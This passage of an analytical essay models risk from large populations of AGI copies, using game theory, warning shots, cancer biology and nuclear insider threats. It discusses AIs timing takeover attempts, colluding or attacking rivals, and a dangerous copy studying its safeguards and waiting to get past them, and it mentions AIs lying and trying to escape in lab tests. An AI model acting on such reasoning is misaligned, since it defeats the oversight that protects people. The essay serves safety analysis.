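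According to the argument, rivals might also fail to hold an alliance together. In its example, two AIs that both wait score 50 each. If one attacks first, it scores 51 and the victim 10, and if both attack, each scores 20. An AI gains by attacking whatever the other does, so they may end up with 20 each instead of 50. If one AI comes close to victory, the others may join with people to bring it down. But worse outcomes are also possible under the argument, such as a group of AIs that grows faster by sharing knowledge and destroys any that refuse to join.

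The pressure to hurry may not last among drifting copies. If ten copies a year turned dangerous, the number of contenders would double in the second year, but grow by only 50% in the third and about 33% in the fourth. A copy whose strength doubled every year would soon have good reason to wait, because its strength would be growing faster than the number of contenders. The argument for hurrying also assumes that the copies have single-minded goals. A copy that wanted only some resources of its own could live with rivals. Regular resets would bring back the urgency, because a copy due to lose its values at the end of the month would have to act before then.

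Poor judgement is probably a more dependable source of early failures. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) expects some early AGIs to be faulty, and argues that a premature attack by a foolish one could ruin the plans of cleverer ones. titotal calls all of this highly uncertain speculation, but the unilateralist's curse supports it. Suppose ten dangerous copies would all do better to wait, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that its moment has come. There is then an 82% chance that at least one acts too soon. A larger group of plotters is therefore more likely to give itself away, just as a larger group of well-meaning copies is more likely to blunder. This effect disappears if the plotters are so alike that they all judge the moment the same way.

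### What people would make of a warning

Someone still has to recognise that a failed attempt was an attempt. The essayist Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what alarms one person may look to another like a minor, easily fixed bug. If the developer catches half of all attempts but treats only one in ten of those as a reason to stop, the limit rises from 2% to 17%.

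*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that people would respond well to warnings. It points out that AIs have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that people have usually reacted with indifference. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and correct them. AI developers, by contrast, mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

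*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) argues that a disaster might lead to effective action only if, among other things, it came in time, shocked people, clearly involved AI, and turned them against further AI development. A pandemic created with AI would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and many people would want more AI to help fight it. After a cyberattack, companies would probably call for more AI in defence. The paper concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response.

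Both of these works are about whole societies, which have to agree on a policy. A developer that catches one of its own copies has an easier task, because it knows that AI was responsible and can switch off the others without asking anyone. But it would then lose the income from all of them, so it would be tempted to delete only the offender and keep running the rest. If it did that each time, and the other copies behaved as before, ten attempts would again carry a risk of nearly 10%.

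Variety among the copies makes that temptation stronger. One caught attempt is strong evidence against all the other copies if they are much alike, but it is no evidence about the rest if they have drifted independently, and the developer could then honestly argue that this one was an exception. Early failures are therefore most likely in a varied population, where each one gives the developer the least reason to stop.

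## What cancer and disloyal guards show about large populations

Nobody has run a large population of continual learners for years to see how often one turns dangerous, but two existing populations have a similar problem. An animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg and then mutate separately, and a single cell can start a tumour that kills the whole animal. Nuclear sites rely on guards for protection, but any one guard might help a thief or a terrorist.

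### Why large animals should get more cancer

Most mutations are harmless, but some let a cell escape the normal controls on its growth. If a mouse had a 5% chance of getting cancer in its lifetime, then by the at-least-one formula, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells and the same risk per cell would be practically certain to get it. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet the two species have fairly similar cancer risks. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who was studying how tumours form in mice (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*).

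A long life should raise cancer risk even more than a large body does. As Lynch (2025) explains in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, most cancers need five or six mutations, and the risk of many cancers rises with roughly the sixth power of age. In a simple model based on this, doubling an animal's size doubles its risk, but doubling its lifespan multiplies the risk by 2⁶, or 64. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as its small relative, the rock hyrax, and lives about three times as long, so the model predicts a risk about 1.4 million times higher. (Lynch gives 13 million because of an arithmetic error.) The observed cancer rate is about 4.5% in both species.

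### What zoo records show

The best evidence comes from animals that died in zoos, where vets usually examine the body. In 2015, Lisa Abegglen and colleagues compared 832 records of these examinations from 36 mammal species and found no link between cancer deaths and either size or lifespan. They also estimated from the records of 644 captive elephants that about 5% die of cancer, compared with up to 25% of people, according to the review *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma*.

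*Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used data on 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species. Body mass accounted for only 0.78% of the variation in cancer deaths between species. In the paper's model, doubling an animal's weight slightly lowered its risk, for example from 3.82% at 1 kg to 3.71% at 2 kg, but this could easily be due to chance. Doubling life expectancy raised the risk by about 25%, which could also be due to chance and is far less than a 64-fold increase. Diet predicted risk better than size did. Mammals that often eat other mammals had a higher risk, perhaps because they catch cancer-causing infections from their prey.

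Two studies published in 2025 did find an increase with size. The first covers 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and appeared earlier as a preprint by Compton, Harris and colleagues (2023), *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*. In the preprint, the share of animals with any tumour, benign or malignant, rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass. For malignant tumours alone, the rise was 0.65 points and could have been due to chance. The published version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), reports that malignant tumours were more common in larger species only when the analysis allowed for length of pregnancy, because species with long pregnancies get less cancer.

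Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, found a clearer link between body size and cancer across 263 species. They modelled the number of malignant tumours in each species instead of the percentage of animals affected. The slope, which would be zero if size made no difference, was 0.126 for birds and mammals (95% interval 0.029 to 0.221) and 0.403 for amphibians and reptiles (0.086 to 0.756). Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had fewer tumours than expected for their present size. Butler and colleagues estimate that rapid size change in its ancestors reduced the Asian elephant's expected rate by 56%, to about that of a tiger.

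The disagreement is partly about statistical methods. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the zoo data and found a link between size and tumours in some datasets and animal groups but not in others. Lynch concludes that Peto's paradox is false in the strict sense, because larger species do get more cancer, but true in the looser sense that they get less than their size would suggest.

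The looser sense matters more for AI copies. Going from a 30-gram mouse to a five-tonne elephant takes about five tenfold increases in mass, so the rise that Compton and colleagues measured would add only about 11 percentage points. If the risk per cell were constant, the at-least-one formula would make cancer practically certain in the elephant.

### Defences that grow with the body

The formula predicts cancer risk better within a species than between species. Taller people get more cancer than shorter ones, and larger dogs get more than smaller ones. A large dog has more cells than a small dog but about the same defences, whereas elephants seem to have evolved better defences as the species became larger. Similarly, a developer who goes from 1,000 copies to 100,000 without improving the safeguards raises the risk that one will turn dangerous.

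One defence is that a cell needs several mutations to become cancerous, so a modestly lower mutation rate can protect a much larger body. An elephant has about 100 times as many cells as a person, but *Risk Factors* reports that in one mathematical model, a mutation rate 2.17 times lower would make up for this. The result is nearly the same if a cell needs six independent mutations, because 2.17 to the sixth power is about 104. If a single mutation could make a cell cancerous, the rate would have to be 100 times lower.

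Copies of an AGI would benefit in the same way if several independent safeguards all had to fail before a copy became dangerous. With six safeguards, a developer could run a million copies at about the same risk as a single copy by making each safeguard ten times less likely to fail. A single safeguard would have to be made a million times less likely to fail. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but many of the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compared fail under the same conditions.

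Damaged cells can also destroy themselves. When DNA is damaged, a protein made by the gene TP53 stops the cell from dividing, starts repairs or kills the cell. Humans have two copies of this gene, and *From humans to hydra* reports that Abegglen and colleagues counted 40 in elephants. Their laboratory tests, described in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, showed that elephant cells killed themselves most often after DNA damage, healthy human cells less often, and cells from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who have one faulty copy of TP53, least often.

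The evidence that the extra genes explain why elephants get so little cancer is incomplete. When Compton and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to DNA damage, the species with stronger responses did not have significantly fewer tumours. In *How elephants beat cancer*, Gaughran, Pless and Stearns (2016) also ask whether the extra genes have drawbacks. A cell that destroys itself too readily is no use to the body, just as an AI copy that shut itself down at every doubt would get little work done.

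The immune system also finds and kills abnormal cells, much as sound copies are supposed to stop unsound ones in the diversity argument. Compton and colleagues note that both this surveillance and a cell's own responses to damage become less effective with age.

These defences can keep up with a growing body because each new cell has its own TP53 genes, and a larger animal can have more immune cells. A developer could imitate this by training every copy to pause and report any change it notices in its own values, instead of relying on a fixed number of human supervisors. Adding copies would then increase protection as well as danger, which makes the weakest-link argument less strong.

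But a safeguard inside a copy can drift along with the rest of it. TP53 is mutated in more than half of human cancers, according to *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology*. A safeguard can also be faulty from the start. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome are born with one faulty copy of TP53 in every cell.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Each new guard might be an insider who helps attackers. Guards might also do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel well protected might take greater risks.

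Sagan explains the first danger with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it might also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing (far too high for a real engine) and the plane can fly on any one engine, the chance of losing the plane is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three.

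In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that guards affect each other but argues that the best number of guards depends on how strongly they do, which no public data show. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn finds this implausible because experienced managers around the world use large guard forces. In one of his alternatives, each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by only 5% of its current value.

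This table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack if each has a separate chance of doing so. The last column adds an illustrative 1% chance that any given guard is an insider who can defeat the whole force:

| Guards | Sagan's shirking | Bunn's milder shirking | Milder shirking and possible insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 91.7% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
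| 4 | 76.0% | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 99.5% | 93.6% |
| 20 | 0% | 99.9% | 81.7% |

If shirking is mild and nobody is disloyal, twenty guards stop almost every attack. If some guards might be disloyal, the best number is four, and twenty guards do worse than two.

The last column assumes that one insider is enough to defeat everyone else, which is also the third premise of the weakest-link argument. Bunn points out that one insider is less likely to be enough against a larger force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With twenty guards, it becomes nineteen against four. A larger force also has enough people to require two for any critical task, a standard rule in handling nuclear weapons. Extra guards help much less, though, if a traitor only has to open a door while alone.

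Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a country that keeps hiring guards until people feel safe. Hiring backfired when the capacity to supervise guards did not grow, because each new guard was a possible infiltrator and left less supervision for the rest. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. The simulation explores Sagan's assumptions and does not test them against real sites, but a developer could have the same problem if it adds copies faster than it adds ways to check them.

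### Insiders in real organisations

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, collects cases of betrayal from nuclear sites, armies, banks and other organisations. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In one database, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. These figures describe thefts that happened, not how likely any one guard is to become disloyal. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that such an event can be unlikely on any given day but highly likely over time.

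Checking people before hiring them often fails because many insiders become disloyal only later. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Even thorough testing before release can likewise miss a continual learner that becomes dangerous later.

A single event can also make several guards disloyal at once. In June 1984, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, officials added guards at her home to protect her from outside attackers. In October, two of her Sikh guards, a long-standing favourite and one of the new guards, killed her. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, although many nuclear security systems are designed for only one insider.

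The diversity argument depends on the loyal members of a population noticing a disloyal one and acting. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried colleagues or supervisors, but their organisations ignored the signs. Before the US Army major Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force knew of his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each wrongly thought the other was monitoring him. Loyal copies of an AI might likewise notice that another copy was changing and leave it to someone else to report, unless the developer made one of them clearly responsible for reporting it.

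Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in its rocket booster, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would affect the first ring, and their managers wanted to postpone. The managers changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold weakened both. Other researchers blame political pressure or NASA's habits instead, so overconfidence in the backup may be only part of the explanation.

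A developer might similarly give copies riskier jobs because other copies were watching, even though one piece of news could make the watchers disloyal too. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overconfidence alone did not make security backfire, but it left the system with so little margin of safety that insiders could easily make it backfire.

### Where the comparisons fail

Tumours can evolve ways around the body's defences because the cells that survive and divide fastest leave the most descendants. But cancer cells cannot plan, so they cannot deliberately behave well until the immune system is weak. A dangerous copy of the AI could study the safeguards and wait for a chance to get past them. It might also do its harm alone, whereas a cancer cell usually has to multiply enormously before it can kill, which gives the body time to respond.

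Unlike cancer cells, guards plan, but they cannot duplicate themselves as a dangerous copy might. They also come from different families and have led different lives, so one disloyal guard is usually weak evidence that the others are disloyal, whereas a dangerous copy found in the first week would be strong evidence against all the rest. But a developer can test a copy thousands of times from the same saved state, delete it or reset it, which no employer can do with a guard.

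Elephants evolved better defences against cancer over millions of years, because animals that died young of it left fewer offspring. A developer could learn from failures in the same way only if the failures were small enough to recover from. The elephant's defences also still fail at a rate that would be unacceptable for AGI. About one captive elephant in twenty dies of cancer, but the species survives because each tumour kills only one animal.
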